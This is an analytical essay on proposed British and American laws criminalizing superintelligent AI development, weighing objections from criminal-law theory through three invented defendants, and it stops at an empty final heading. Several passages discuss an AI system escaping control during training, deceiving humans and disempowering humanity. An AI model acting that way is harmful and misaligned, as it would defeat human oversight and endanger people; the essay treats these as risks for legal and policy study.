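# Objections to criminalizing the early development of superintelligent AI: remote harm, preventive justice and vagueness

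## What the proposed offenses would punish

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that exceeds human ability across most domains. Several companies are working toward it, and some AI researchers, including employees of those companies, think it could escape human control and kill or disempower humanity. In September 2026, British and American legislators introduced bills that would make developing ASI a crime. The maximum sentence would be life imprisonment under the British bill and 20 years under the American one.

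Unlike most serious crimes, the proposed offenses would not require a victim. Under the British draft, a prosecutor could win a conviction without showing that anyone was harmed or that a superintelligence ever existed. The draft also covers research that merely brings superintelligence closer. Lawyers and philosophers have long debated how far removed from an injury conduct may be and still be treated as a crime, and much of the opposition to the two bills draws on that debate.

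### From finished harm back to precursor work

In criminal law, harm is damage to something a person has a claim to keep, such as life, health or property. A thief who takes a bicycle, for example, harms its owner. Risk is the chance of harm, and it can exist even when no harm results, as when a driver runs a red light at an intersection that happens to be empty.

Courts also look at the defendant's state of mind. People act with intention when they aim at a result, as a boy does when he throws a stone to break a window. They act recklessly when they take a substantial and unjustified risk, which in most legal systems must be one they knew about. The boy is reckless if he hears children playing behind a wall and throws the stone over it anyway, hoping to miss them. If it never crossed his mind that anyone might be there, most lawyers would call him negligent instead, and negligence is rarely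 enough for a grave crime.

An inchoate offense is a crime of taking a step toward another crime, such as agreeing with a friend to rob a shop, even if the police stop you both on the way. An endangerment offense is a crime of creating a risk, such as driving drunk, even if the driver gets home safely.

Arson shows how these fit on a scale. At one end, the house has burned down. A step back is the attempt, where the arsonist pours gasoline through the letterbox but his match goes out. For an attempt, English law requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory", while the Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have borrowed from, requires a "substantial step". Before that comes preparation, when he buys the gasoline and walks past the house at night to see when the lights go off. Usually he has committed no crime yet, though legislatures have made exceptions, notably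 for terrorism. Further back still is precursor work, such as a chemist inventing a firelighter that burns longer. She does not plan to burn down a house, and perhaps nobody will ever misuse her invention.

The earlier an act comes in the lead-up to a harm, the less certain the harm is and the more it depends on other people's choices. The law of attempt makes up for this by requiring intent. A man who tries to set fire to a house but whose match fails goes to prison because he meant to burn it.

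The ASI offenses differ from ordinary attempts in what the offender intends. A developer who sets out to build a superintelligence intends to build it, but he probably hopes to avoid the catastrophe that is the reason for the ban. He may sincerely expect the machine to cure cancer. With respect to the catastrophe, he looks more like a drunk driver, who risks harm without intending it, than an arsonist, who intends the damage.

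### The British draft

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. The parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the bill in the House of Commons on September 8, 2026. The clause numbers and wording here come from ControlAI's May 2026 draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, and the parliamentary text may differ. A law firm's account of the introduction, Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, quotes the definition of an ASI system with "capability" where the May draft has "capabilities", which is either a copying error or a sign that someone revised the text over the summer.

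The draft defines an ASI system by the damage it could do to the security of the British state, without mentioning how it compares with a human mind. The draft bases several offenses on this definition.

| Clause | Conduct | State of mind | Maximum for an individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7(1)(a) | Activities designed to develop ASI or facilitate its development | Intention | Life |
| 7(1)(b) | Activities that risk developing ASI or facilitating its development | Reckless disregard | Life |
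| 9 | Deploying or operating ASI | Intention | Life |
| 14 | Pursuing a "precursor accelerant" | Intention | Life |
| 13(9) | Failing to take prescribed precautions | None stated; a reasonable excuse is a defense | Fine |
| 19 | Giving false information, or concealing or destroying records | Intention to conceal | Two years |

Much of the draft's reach comes from the word "facilitate" in clause 7. Under clause 7(2), work designed to materially improve a "precursor skill" automatically counts as designed to facilitate ASI, as does work on a "precursor accelerant".

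A precursor skill, under clause 5, is an AI capability whose growth people could reasonably take as a sign that ASI is getting near, and which the Home Secretary has listed in regulations. Four skills must go on the list:

- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into acts that foreseeably cause serious harm
- acquiring money or credit
- designing or procuring dangerous technology, such as biological weapons

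Each skill counts only if the system can use it "independently", that is, without meaningful human direction over the steps that matter. The Home Secretary can add skills if Parliament approves.

Clause 6 defines a precursor accelerant as a scientific or technological goal that would make ASI significantly more likely or more feasible. The only compulsory entry is automated AI research and development, which means getting AI systems to do a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". A system has that autonomy when it sets or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research, and no human has specified or approved them before each material stage. Clause 14 makes intentional work of this kind a crime without requiring the prosecutor to connect it to any actual superintelligence project, and clause 18 applies the same penalties as for building ASI.

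The draft treats computing power more leniently, as a "precursor resource". Large suppliers would have to keep registers of who uses it and report to the government, but owning a large amount of it would not be an offense.

Clause 7(1)(a) requires less intent than the word "intentionally" suggests. Read literally, it requires only that the defendant engage in the activity on purpose, because clause 7(2) defines certain activities as designed to facilitate ASI. Someone who deliberately improves a listed skill could therefore commit the offense without thinking about superintelligence. This is the natural reading, though a court might resist it because English judges presume that a grave crime requires a guilty mind.

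Clause 7(1)(b) is broader because it covers recklessness. Under clause 8, people are reckless if there was a substantial risk that their work could develop or facilitate ASI and they either went ahead despite it or "failed to give due consideration" to it, where a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would have acted otherwise. Someone who never thought about the risk could therefore be reckless. The draft also presumes a substantial risk in some cases. Precautions count in the defendant's favor, but, oddly, the court need not consider those meant to manage the dangers of an ASI system once it exists rather than to prevent its development, so a laboratory that had put all its effort into containment might get no credit for it.

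Under clause 7(3), it would be no defense to a charge of intentional development that the defendant meant to produce benefits, followed a voluntary safety code, or did the work as an adjunct to research with another purpose. AI companies therefore could not use their own safety policies as a defense, though under clause 17(4) the sentencing judge would have to consider any steps the offender took to reduce the risk, along with the offender's seniority and cooperation.

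For a company, the maximum fine would be £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and a court could add daily fines while the offense continues. On conviction, the court would also have to order the forfeiture of the relevant model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), data, code and hardware, and normally their destruction. Under Clause 22, an individual who is even partly responsible for another's offense, or who takes part in activities that contribute to it, would be treated as having committed it too, unless they establish a defense. Someone who lives abroad and directs the work could still be liable if a substantial part of it happens in the United Kingdom.

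Clause 20 of the draft, which sets the fine for ignoring precautions, mistakenly refers to clause 13(7), a minister's duty to review an assessment, instead of clause 13(9), which contains the offense. A parliamentary committee would presumably catch the error. The draft also lets ministers act without prosecuting, for example by issuing a notice that suspends a particular activity.

### The American bill

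Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on developing or deploying artificial superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal agency has safety rules in force. The agency would monitor the most capable systems and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* puts the threshold for the pause at 10^25 operations, counting all the computation used to train a model.

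The permanent ban would cover AI that either performs beyond human cognition or has the capacity to disempower humanity. The sponsors reworded the definition between announcing the bill and introducing it.

This bill also prohibits systems that display "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. In the sponsors' release announcing the bill, republished by the Orlando Advocate, Casar also named the capacity of AI to develop new AI in place of humans. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he called this "recursive self-improvement". As reported, these are traits of a system that someone has built. Clause 14 of the British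 draft applies earlier, to the pursuit of a research goal, whether or not the research succeeds.

Critics think the list of traits is far too broad. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) claims that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says only that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot, so it could still prohibit some. If Reason is right, the bill threatens people with prison over products already on sale, and the debate about punishing remote future harm covers only part of what the bill would do.

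The penalties apply to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bans or the pause. Individuals face up to 20 years in prison. Companies face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that normally means ending a company's legal existence. Tom's Guide mentions losing authorization to operate and forfeiting assets and intellectual property. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, compares the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

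It is less clear what state of mind the American offense requires. Tom's Guide reports that prison would await "certain company decisionmakers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly violate the law". The sponsors' summary specifies no mental element, and its reference to attempts fits awkwardly with recklessness, because an attempt ordinarily requires intention in criminal law. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) says only that the 20-year maximum applies "in some cases". Recklessness is the best reading for now, but it rests on one press account.

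### Where the bills stand

Neither bill is close to becoming law. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbench MP a few minutes to argue for a new law. Such bills seldom pass without government support, which he does not have. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported on the day of introduction that the government would not back the ban but was exploring narrower measures against national-security risks. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) described a September 11 letter urging the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. Its signatories included 15 former ministers. The government held that the bill was not the right approach.

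The second reading, normally the first debate on a bill's principles, was due on November 13. Five days later, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described a forthcoming debate, led by a Plaid Cymru MP, as the first on the subject, which suggests that the Commons did not debate Sobel's bill on November 13.

Burnham has since moved somewhat closer to the sponsors' view of the danger, but not to their remedy. On November 30 he told the Liaison Committee, which questions prime ministers on behalf of the Commons, that AI able to improve itself without human direction would be a tipping point. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails he wants other countries to agree on, covering human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. None of them would ban development or make it a crime.

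The bill is S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. Landes reports that both versions remained in committee after the November midterm elections, in which Democrats won both chambers. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The new majorities improve its chances of a hearing more than its chances of enactment, since President Trump told the United Nations in September, as Common Dreams reported, that his government would "only encourage superintelligence". The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, shares the sponsors' worry and praised them in Roll Call for taking the issue seriously, but called for "a more measured approach".

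### Three test defendants

Arguments about these offenses are easier to assess with concrete examples, here three invented people. Suppose that all three work in Britain, that the May draft is law, and that the Home Secretary's lists contain only the compulsory items.

The chief executive of a large AI company orders a training run, the long computation in which a model learns from data, and publicly announces it as a step toward superintelligence. The obvious charge is intentional development under clause 7(1)(a). His announcement is strong evidence of intent, although his lawyers would point out that "superintelligence" in a press release may not mean an ASI system as the draft defines one. The fallback charge is reckless development under clause 7(1)(b). The company's voluntary safety policy is no defense to the main charge, and the judge must consider his seniority in sentencing.

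The engineer works in computer security, improving a model's ability to find software flaws so that defenders can repair them before attackers get in. She has no interest in superintelligence. But the ability to break into systems is a precursor skill, and a model that gets better at finding flaws may well get better at breaking in. Her work could therefore fall under clause 7(1)(a) by way of clause 7(2)(a), and clause 7(3) rules out her protective purpose as a defense. She might argue that finding a weakness differs from exploiting it, or that her model does nothing "independently" because a human directs every step that matters. She could also face the recklessness charge, or a fine under clause 13(9) if she skipped a prescribed precaution.

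The doctoral student uses an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, to design, train and test small models overnight. She chose the general topic and reads the results in the morning, but she does not approve each stage in advance. That matches the description of automated AI research in clause 6 closely enough to expose her to a charge under clause 14, and to one under clause 7(1)(a) by way of clause 7(2)(b). The clause has no minimum size, so models that would fit on a laptop count as much as the chief executive's. Her maximum sentence would be life imprisonment, the same as his. The sentencing factors in clause 17(4) might have helped her most, but they expressly cover only offenses in Part 2 of the draft, and clause 14 is in Part 3.

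## The objection that the harm is too remote to be blamed on the developer

Human extinction would clearly be a harm, but it is less clear that a doctoral student or engineer doing early work on superintelligent AI would be responsible for it in a sense that could justify imprisoning them beforehand. Philosophers of criminal law call a harm remote when the prohibited act does not itself cause it, and it arises, if at all, through later events, other people's choices or the accumulation of many acts. They developed their ideas by considering guns, drunk driving and begging, so applying them to AI takes some interpretation.

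### Weighing harm against liberty

The usual starting point is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which argues that society may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. This view is now known as the harm principle, and the American philosopher Joel Feinberg gave it its standard modern form in *Harm to Others* (1984). Feinberg held that preventing harm to people other than the offender is always a good reason for a criminal law, provided that nothing else would work as well without sacrificing more of other values. *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation* (Duff and Marshall 2015) points out that Mill thought preventing harm was the only good reason for coercion, while Feinberg allowed that there might be others. Feinberg also counted a setback as a harm only if it wrongs the person who suffers it, so a shopkeeper who loses customers to a better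 shop is worse off but has not been harmed in Feinberg's sense.

If the danger from superintelligence is real, a ban passes this test easily. But legislators still have to decide how serious and how likely a harm must be before they make a crime of something that might lead to it. Andrew Simester and Andreas von Hirsch, in their book *Crimes, Harms, and Wrongs* (2011), call the usual method the standard harms analysis. Ferzan (2013), in *Prevention, Wrongdoing, and the Harm Principle's Breaking Point*, a review of the book, sets out the steps:

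1. Ask how grave the eventual harm would be and how likely it is. The graver and likelier it is, the stronger the case for a crime.
2. Weigh against this the social value of the conduct and the degree to which a ban would intrude on people's choices.
3. Check for rights, such as privacy and free expression, that would rule out the ban whatever the weighing showed.

Simester and von Hirsch think the method is incomplete because it treats liberty as one weight among others and doesn't fix how heavy that weight is. When the possible harm is human extinction, it is hard to see how liberty could ever outweigh it. Even a slight chance of extinction would seem to outweigh the student's interest in finishing her thesis, her old teacher's interest in teaching the mathematics she uses, and the shop's interest in selling her a laptop. Nobody proposes to jail the teacher, but a legislator who relies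 only on weighing has trouble explaining why not.

The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt argued in 1999 that the harm principle had collapsed because people could find some harm in almost anything, so the principle no longer ruled much out. Von Hirsch (2014), in *Harm and Wrongdoing in Criminalisation Theory*, answered that Harcourt had overlooked that the principle could be rescued by adding a requirement of fair imputation. Von Hirsch had been developing that requirement since *Extending the Harm Principle* (1996).

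### What fair imputation adds

Simester and von Hirsch build their theory on the fact that convicting someone publicly declares him a wrongdoer. They argue that people have a right not to be "falsely censured as criminals", so the state must explain what the defendant did wrong. It isn't enough that he made a bad outcome slightly more likely. It must also be just to hold him responsible for the later harm. This is the requirement of fair imputation, and Ferzan stresses that they treat it as a matter of principle, not as one more consideration to weigh.

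The objection is awkward for supporters of the AI bills because their main argument is the size of the catastrophe. According to the objection, a bigger catastrophe strengthens the case for preventing it without making any particular person more responsible for it.

Simester and von Hirsch also require that the eventual harm be one the state could properly criminalize if someone caused it directly. They reject John Kaplan's argument that drug use undermines the work ethic, because laziness is not a crime. Mass death caused by a superintelligence meets this requirement, and so does a violent seizure of power. A gradual loss of control might not. Suppose people hand more and more decisions to machines because the machines decide better, until humans have no real say in anything. That could be a disaster, but it is hard to identify anyone who committed a crime.

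Von Hirsch distinguishes several ways conduct can lead to remote harm. The conduct may be usually but not always dangerous, the harm may depend on someone else's choice, or the harm may occur only if many people contribute. AI development can involve all of these at once, and the conditions for fair blame differ for each.

### Conduct that is usually dangerous

Lawyers call this abstract endangerment, and the usual example is drunk driving. In German law, as Duff and Marshall describe it, driving while too drunk to drive safely is punishable by up to one year in prison, and the prosecutor does not have to show that anyone was nearby. If the driver actually endangered somebody, the maximum rises to five years.

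A fixed alcohol limit is harder to justify. In England it is an offense to drive with more than a set amount of alcohol in the body, but some people can drive safely above that limit. Most of them don't know they can, so they still take an unreasonable risk, like a driver who rounds a blind bend on the wrong side of the road and happens to meet nobody. But a driver who knows from tests that this much alcohol does not affect her driving neither creates an unreasonable risk nor takes one, so it is unclear what she has done wrong.

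Simester and von Hirsch offer four answers. First, a legislature cannot write a workable rule that covers every dangerous driver and no safe ones. Second, drivers misjudge their own safety. Third, everyone benefits from the rule, so opting out is selfish. Fourth, other drivers rely on people to follow the rule, so breaking it is dangerous even when the driver is skilled.

Ferzan finds none of these arguments convincing as they stand. Lowering the standard of proof would also convict more guilty people, but she does not think that justifies punishing innocent ones. Selfishness may be a fault, but it is not what the defendant is charged with. The reliance argument makes sense for traffic rules but much less sense elsewhere. A couple who break an age-of-consent law, for example, do not make sex more dangerous for everyone else. Where breaking a rule does endanger others, she would punish people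 for creating that danger, in proportion to its size.

The chief executive is more like the driver on the blind bend than the driver who took the tests, because nobody has built a superintelligence and so nobody knows how to do it safely. The point about reliance also applies to him. Rival companies will probably hold back only while they believe that everyone else is holding back, and he has just announced that he isn't. In his defense, he can say that courts know drunk driving is dangerous because so many drunk drivers have crashed. There is no such record for training runs aimed at superintelligence, so calling them usually dangerous is a forecast, though perhaps a good one.

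The student, by contrast, has excellent grounds for believing that models small enough to fit on a laptop will not overpower humanity, so she is much more like the driver who knows she is safe. She would also give up more by obeying the rule, because she would have to abandon her research, whereas a driver who has had too much to drink can take a taxi. If she carried on, she could face life imprisonment under the British draft, while the German driver who was unfit to drive but endangered nobody faces at most a year.

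### Harm through other people's choices

A man leaves a gun and ammunition in his parked car. Someone breaks in, takes the gun and shoots a stranger. Lawyers use the Latin phrase *novus actus interveniens* for a new act that breaks the causal chain between the first person's conduct and the harm. In a 1989 article on the doctrine, Glanville Williams asked when someone is causally responsible for harm that another person's later act most immediately causes. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) takes that article as its starting point.

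Simester and von Hirsch argue that making a harm possible is not enough to share the blame for it. Adults are "distinctively responsible for the consequences of their own actions", and the shooting was the thief's action. The owner shares the blame only if he has what they call normative involvement in the thief's choice, meaning that he in some way endorsed or supported it. Urging someone to commit a crime or advising him how to do it counts as involvement, but doing something that others may imitate does not. For products, they judge the supplier's involvement by the product's core function. Cars have legitimate uses and military flamethrowers do not, so supplying a flamethrower supports what the buyer does with it. In borderline cases, they think the legislature should require proof that the supplier intended the product for criminal use. Von Hirsch adds that a person can be normatively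 involved without intending the eventual harm, or even being aware of it, if his conduct gives enough support to the later choice.

In *The Moral Limits of Criminalizing Remote Harms*, Baker draws a more definite list from the law on accomplices. A person is normatively involved in someone else's crime if she knowingly assists it, intentionally encourages it or underwrites it. Baker applies this to passive begging. According to the "broken windows" theory, minor disorder leads criminals to think that nobody is policing an area, so a man who sits quietly with a paper cup may attract robbers to the street. Some people would ban begging for that reason, but Baker objects that the ban would punish the beggar for an inadvertent effect of his begging. He has no part in the robber's decision and may well be robbed himself.

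By these standards, the engineer has a good defense. She improves a model's ability to find software flaws so that people can repair them. If criminals get hold of the model, or another company uses her methods to build something much more dangerous, she did not choose that outcome, just as the beggar did not choose the robbery. The core function of her work is debatable, since attackers and defenders both begin by finding the flaw, but in a borderline case like this Simester and von Hirsch would want proof that she intended criminal use. Under the British draft, by contrast, her protective purpose would not be a defense.

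The people who might come between the three defendants and a catastrophe fall into several groups, and the answer differs somewhat for each.

Later developers are intervening agents. Suppose the student publishes her results and a company uses them to build a superintelligence. The company's managers are adults who chose to break the law. On Baker's account, the student would share responsibility if she knew what the company was building and sent it her code to help. It is much harder to call it knowing assistance if she published a paper for everyone, aware only that somebody might misuse it.

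A gang that steals the chief executive's model weights and runs them is also an intervening agent, like the car thief. Duff and Marshall see some appeal in a civic duty to make it harder for others to commit crimes, but they doubt that citizens would agree on what the duty requires. They think a prudent legislature would write specific rules about who may own a gun and how to store it. The equivalent for AI would be an offense of leaving dangerous model weights poorly guarded. That offense would not support making it a crime to train the model.

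Users who use a lawful model to commit crimes also make their own choices. A general-purpose model looks more like a car than a flamethrower. Supporters of the British bill might reply that a superintelligence is different, because the draft identifies it by the damage it could do. But being able to cause damage does not make that a system's core function, and a system that might also cure cancer has an obvious legitimate use.

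The remaining intervening agent is the defendant himself. A trained model may do nothing until somebody runs it, so the chief executive could still change his mind after training. Simester and von Hirsch argue that banning harmless conduct because it may tempt someone to do harm later treats a competent adult like a child. Ferzan thinks they should take this point further. She imagines Bob, who buys burglar's tools to break into his victim's house and kill him. She and Larry Alexander argue that the state should not punish Bob while he can still avert the harm simply by deciding not to go through with it. The state may stop him, just as a person may act in self-defense before the blow lands, but it needs a further reason to punish him.

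For AI, the answer depends on the engineering question of when a superintelligence would become dangerous. If it would be dangerous only once somebody deployed it, the chief executive is in Bob's position throughout training, and the state could suspend the work but not imprison him for it. If the system could escape during training, deciding whether to start the run would be his last chance to prevent the harm by an act of will, and on Ferzan's view he would unleash the risk by starting it.

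### Why other people's choices may matter less

Ferzan's main criticism concerns normative involvement. She grants that encouraging a crime, or supplying a flamethrower, may be enough for blame, but argues that Simester and von Hirsch have not shown that nothing else is. She quotes examples from the philosopher Michael Moore, who says nobody has a moral privilege to send a jogger across Central Park at night to fetch a pack of cigarettes, or to stack flax beside a railroad whose engines he knows to throw sparks. Only the jogger's case involves a later free choice, by a mugger, but in both cases someone ran an obvious risk at another person's expense for no good reason.

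Cornford, in *Indirect Crimes* (2013), also thinks that other people's likely actions bear on what we ought to do. This is hard to deny with AI. If a company protected dangerous model weights with only a weak password and someone stole them, the company could not excuse itself by saying that the thief freely chose to steal them.

Cornford nevertheless sees something unfair in many crimes of this type. If the law forbids the engineer's work because criminals might misuse it, her freedom to do something valuable depends on whether strangers obey the law. Cornford thinks this raises serious concerns about autonomy and fairness, which count against some indirect crimes but far from all.

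Ferzan would replace the test of normative involvement with a simpler one, whether the defendant took an unjustified risk. She admits that this has "only relocated the question". To decide whether a risk is unjustified, a court or legislature must weigh how bad the harm would be, how likely it is and what good the conduct does, which is the weighing Simester and von Hirsch hoped to restrain. She thinks they cannot avoid it either, because they too accept that taking an unreasonable risk can be wrong. If she is right, opponents of the bills cannot keep the scale of the catastrophe out of the argument about blame. The engineer would then have to defend her work by showing that its benefits justify its risks. She probably could, but that defense is less secure than saying she is not responsible for other people's crimes.

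Baker would even allow the state to override fairness when necessary to prevent harm "of an extraordinarily grave kind". Human extinction surely qualifies, though the crimes that begging supposedly attracts do not. A supporter of the bills could therefore accept everything Baker says about beggars and still argue for prosecuting the engineer. But the supporter would have to show that prosecuting her was necessary, and it would not be if a ban limited to the largest training runs would prevent the same catastrophe. Duff and Marshall mention a similar argument that convicting a drunk driver who knows she is safe is unjust to her but may be necessary.

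### Whether the AI system is an intervening agent

In the cases discussed so far, another person's actions come between the developer's work and the catastrophe. In the scenario that most worries supporters of a ban, the system escapes and kills people, perhaps with no thief, malicious user or rival laboratory involved. Someone who builds a dangerous thing that then acts by itself cannot blame anyone else's free choice for the harm. This is probably the best reply to the objection that the harm is too remote.

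It fits the theory quite well. Duff and Marshall count harm as direct when it follows from the conduct without further human actions or unforeseeable events. They also note that when an intervening agent is not responsible for his actions, as with a young child, the first person cannot so readily shift the blame onto him. A father who leaves a loaded gun within reach of a toddler does little to excuse himself by saying that the toddler pulled the trigger. Likewise, if a man programs his drone to steal a parcel, he is the thief and the drone is his instrument.

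One important difference from that drone is that presumably nobody would have told a superintelligence to kill. This difference concerns the developer's state of mind, not his place in the causal chain. He was reckless, or perhaps only negligent, whereas the drone's owner intended the theft. He might also argue that the escape was unforeseeable, but that would be difficult when the industry's own employees have warned of it.

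An opponent could object that a system able to form plans and outwit the human race is an agent whose choices break the chain of causation. When the car thief shoots someone, his choice breaks the chain because he can answer for the shooting, and because blaming him respects the difference between his life and the gun owner's. An AI system is not a person in law, and no court could call it to account. Nor is it independent of the developer in the way the thief is independent of the gun owner, since the developer's choices in training shaped its goals, even if he did not understand what he was shaping. If courts one day treated AI systems as responsible agents, this argument would need rethinking, though creating a dangerous agent seems unlikely to be more innocent than creating a dangerous tool.

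Supporters of a ban could also use Placani's *When the Risk of Harm Harms* to argue that the harm is present instead of remote. Placani holds that intentionally imposing a risk on people who have not consented can both wrong and harm them. On this view, the chief executive may harm the rest of humanity as soon as he starts a dangerous training run, even if the catastrophe never comes. But the argument applies to intentional impositions of risk, which are wrongful when the balance of reasons is against them. The chief executive will say that the balance favors going ahead because his machine might cure diseases. The student could reply that she has imposed no risk on anybody.

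The remoteness objection is therefore weakest for the chief executive, if his run could itself produce a system that escapes. It is much stronger for the engineer and the student, because other people would have to turn their work into something far more dangerous.

### Many small contributions

One household that throws its garbage into a river does no noticeable damage. If the whole town does the same, people fall ill. Duff and Marshall distinguish this accumulative harm from the case of the stolen gun because each household contributes directly to the pollution, if only minimally, and the first household's dumping does not lead the others to dump theirs.

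Blame here depends on a duty not to add to the total harm, which Duff and Marshall base partly on fairness. A household that dumps its garbage while everyone else pays for collection takes advantage of its neighbors. People will disagree about exactly what the duty requires, so a government has reason to set rules, which will inevitably cover some people whose garbage would have done no harm.

AI research resembles the garbage case in that no single paper is likely to produce superintelligence, while thousands together might. But unlike garbage, a published result does nothing until somebody decides to build on it, so the harm depends on other people's choices, and the question of normative involvement returns. The student's results may also have considerable value, which the garbage does not. And scientists can measure how much pollution a river can take, whereas nobody knows how many advances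 separate today's AI from a superintelligence, or whether the student's work is one of them.

Fairness may still give the developer some reason to stop. If every other laboratory had made a real sacrifice by giving up automated AI research, she would be benefiting from their restraint. That would be a modest wrong, closer to fare-dodging than to manslaughter. A supporter of the bill could reply that even a tiny share of responsibility for human extinction is enormous, but the gravity of the harm cannot establish that she has any share.

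The argument from small contributions is a much weaker defense for the chief executive. If his training run produces the superintelligence, he has contributed far more to the harm than someone who adds one bag of garbage to the river. His run, like most inventions, would depend on decades of other people's research, and he could cite this in his defense. But it has never been a good reason to excuse someone who knowingly takes the last dangerous step.

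### Two reasons to ban something

Duff and Marshall think much of the confusion about remote harm comes from treating the harm principle as a single idea. By their count, Edwards (2014) distinguishes 24 possible versions in *Harm Principles*, but Duff and Marshall concentrate on two.

Under the Harmful Conduct Principle, there is good reason to criminalize a type of conduct if it wrongfully causes harm to others or creates a danger of it. Under the first version of the Harm Prevention Principle, there is good reason to criminalize conduct if doing so would efficiently prevent harm, whether or not the conduct is itself harmful. Duff and Marshall think this version is too permissive, because a useful ban may cover people who have done nothing wrong. In their revised version, the state has good reason to regulate an activity if doing so would efficiently prevent harm, and the question of criminalization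 arises only then.

They illustrate this with road safety. A government might begin by urging people to drive carefully. Some would ignore the advice, and others would not know what it meant in practice. The government could then publish guidelines on speed and alcohol, but many drivers would trust their own skill instead. Finally, it would impose fixed limits, which would bind even the driver who knows she is safe above them, because letting each driver decide would defeat their purpose. If the rules serve the common good and their burdens are reasonable, she has a civic duty to obey them. Breaking them is therefore wrong, even when it endangers nobody, and the state has good reason to make it a crime.

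The choice of principle changes the case for the British draft's ban on precursor work. Under the Harmful Conduct Principle, a prosecutor would need to link each defendant's own work to danger, which is possible for the chief executive, doubtful for the engineer and nearly impossible for the student. Under the Harm Prevention Principle, the state can argue that officials cannot inspect every experiment, that researchers will overrate their own caution, and that a ban on automated AI research works only if everyone obeys it. It can make this argument without claiming that the student's overnight experiments are dangerous. The argument is respectable and avoids most of the difficulties about imputation, because the student would be held responsible for breaking a rule rather than for a distant catastrophe.

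But this argument works only if the ban actually prevents harm, which is uncertain if Britain acts alone and the same research continues in California and Shenzhen. Supporters can say that a national ban would encourage an international one, though they would then be defending it by its diplomatic effects. The burdens on people whose work is safe must also be reasonable. Duff and Marshall consider letting especially skilled drivers earn an exemption by passing a test. The equivalent for AI would be a license for small experiments. But they warn that charging drivers for exemptions would favor the rich, and large AI companies could similarly pay for licenses more easily than doctoral students could.

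The severity of the sentence is the hardest part to justify. Duff and Marshall argue that a driver who breaks the alcohol limit should not be punished for being unfit to drive unless the prosecutor has proved that she was. Their examples of criminalizing conduct in this way come from traffic, workplace safety, tax and pollution, and they expect many such offenses to be minor. The same reasoning could justify convicting the student of breaking a rule against automated AI research, but not imprisoning her for life, because a life sentence treats her as a danger to humanity when the prosecutor would have proved only that she let a program run overnight without approving each stage.

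## The objection that preventive offenses reach too far

Someone who accepts that drunk drivers, and perhaps the chief executive, deserve punishment can still worry about how far preventive offenses will extend. If the state may punish people for creating a risk, it can also punish them for whatever leads up to the risk, and then for whatever leads up to that. Each step back is short and lets the police intervene earlier. The objection is that a government intent on prevention will always have a reason to take another step.

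England's ordinary inchoate offenses would extend liability a step further, because nothing in the British draft excludes them. If the student set her agent running overnight and it crashed before doing any research, she might still be guilty of attempting the clause 14 offense. A friend who had urged her to do it could be guilty of encouraging the offense.

### The duty to protect and the duty of justice

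The best-known British account of such laws is *Preventive Justice*, by the Oxford criminal lawyers Ashworth and Zedner (2014). They start from the state's duty to protect people from harm, which they regard as legitimate and very old. Police who could arrest a murderer but not someone on his way to commit murder would protect very few people.

Their category of preventive offenses is broad, as Lee describes it in *Criminalising Pre-Inchoate Terrorism-Related Offences*. It includes attempts and other inchoate crimes, crimes of preparation, crimes of creating a risk, and offenses that are complete before the real damage happens. Burglary is an example of the last kind, because the burglar need only enter the building intending to steal. Carvalho (2015), in *Review of Preventive justice*, notes that the book details eight ways an offense can depart from the ordinary pattern of a harm plus a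 blameworthy state of mind.

Ashworth and Zedner pair the duty to protect with a duty of justice, which requires respect for the rights of individuals. They accept that the two duties conflict and worry that protection usually takes priority. They propose a list of restraining principles, which Carvalho sees as an attempt to extend the safeguards of ordinary punishment to prevention. Lee, whose doctoral supervisor was Zedner, examines the restraints that scholars and courts have suggested. Under these, legislators should identify a harm and a wrong, require a culpable state of mind, and leave very remote conduct alone. They should also choose the least restrictive measure that will work, check that it is necessary, keep punishment proportionate, draft the law clearly, and respect human rights. Lee finds that these principles often conflict and differ in weight, so a legislator cannot simply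 add up the results.

Some of these safeguards appear in ControlAI's draft, but not where the penalties are heaviest. Before prescribing precautions for developers, the Home Secretary must explain to Parliament why they go no further than the threat requires. The burden on each developer must also be proportionate to the risk. Before issuing an emergency direction, which can halt an activity for up to six months at a time, the Home Secretary must consider whether a less restrictive measure would be enough. The penalty for breaching the precautions is a fine, and the penalty for ignoring a direction is at most two years in prison. Clause 14, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, has no comparable safeguard.

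### Husak's five conditions

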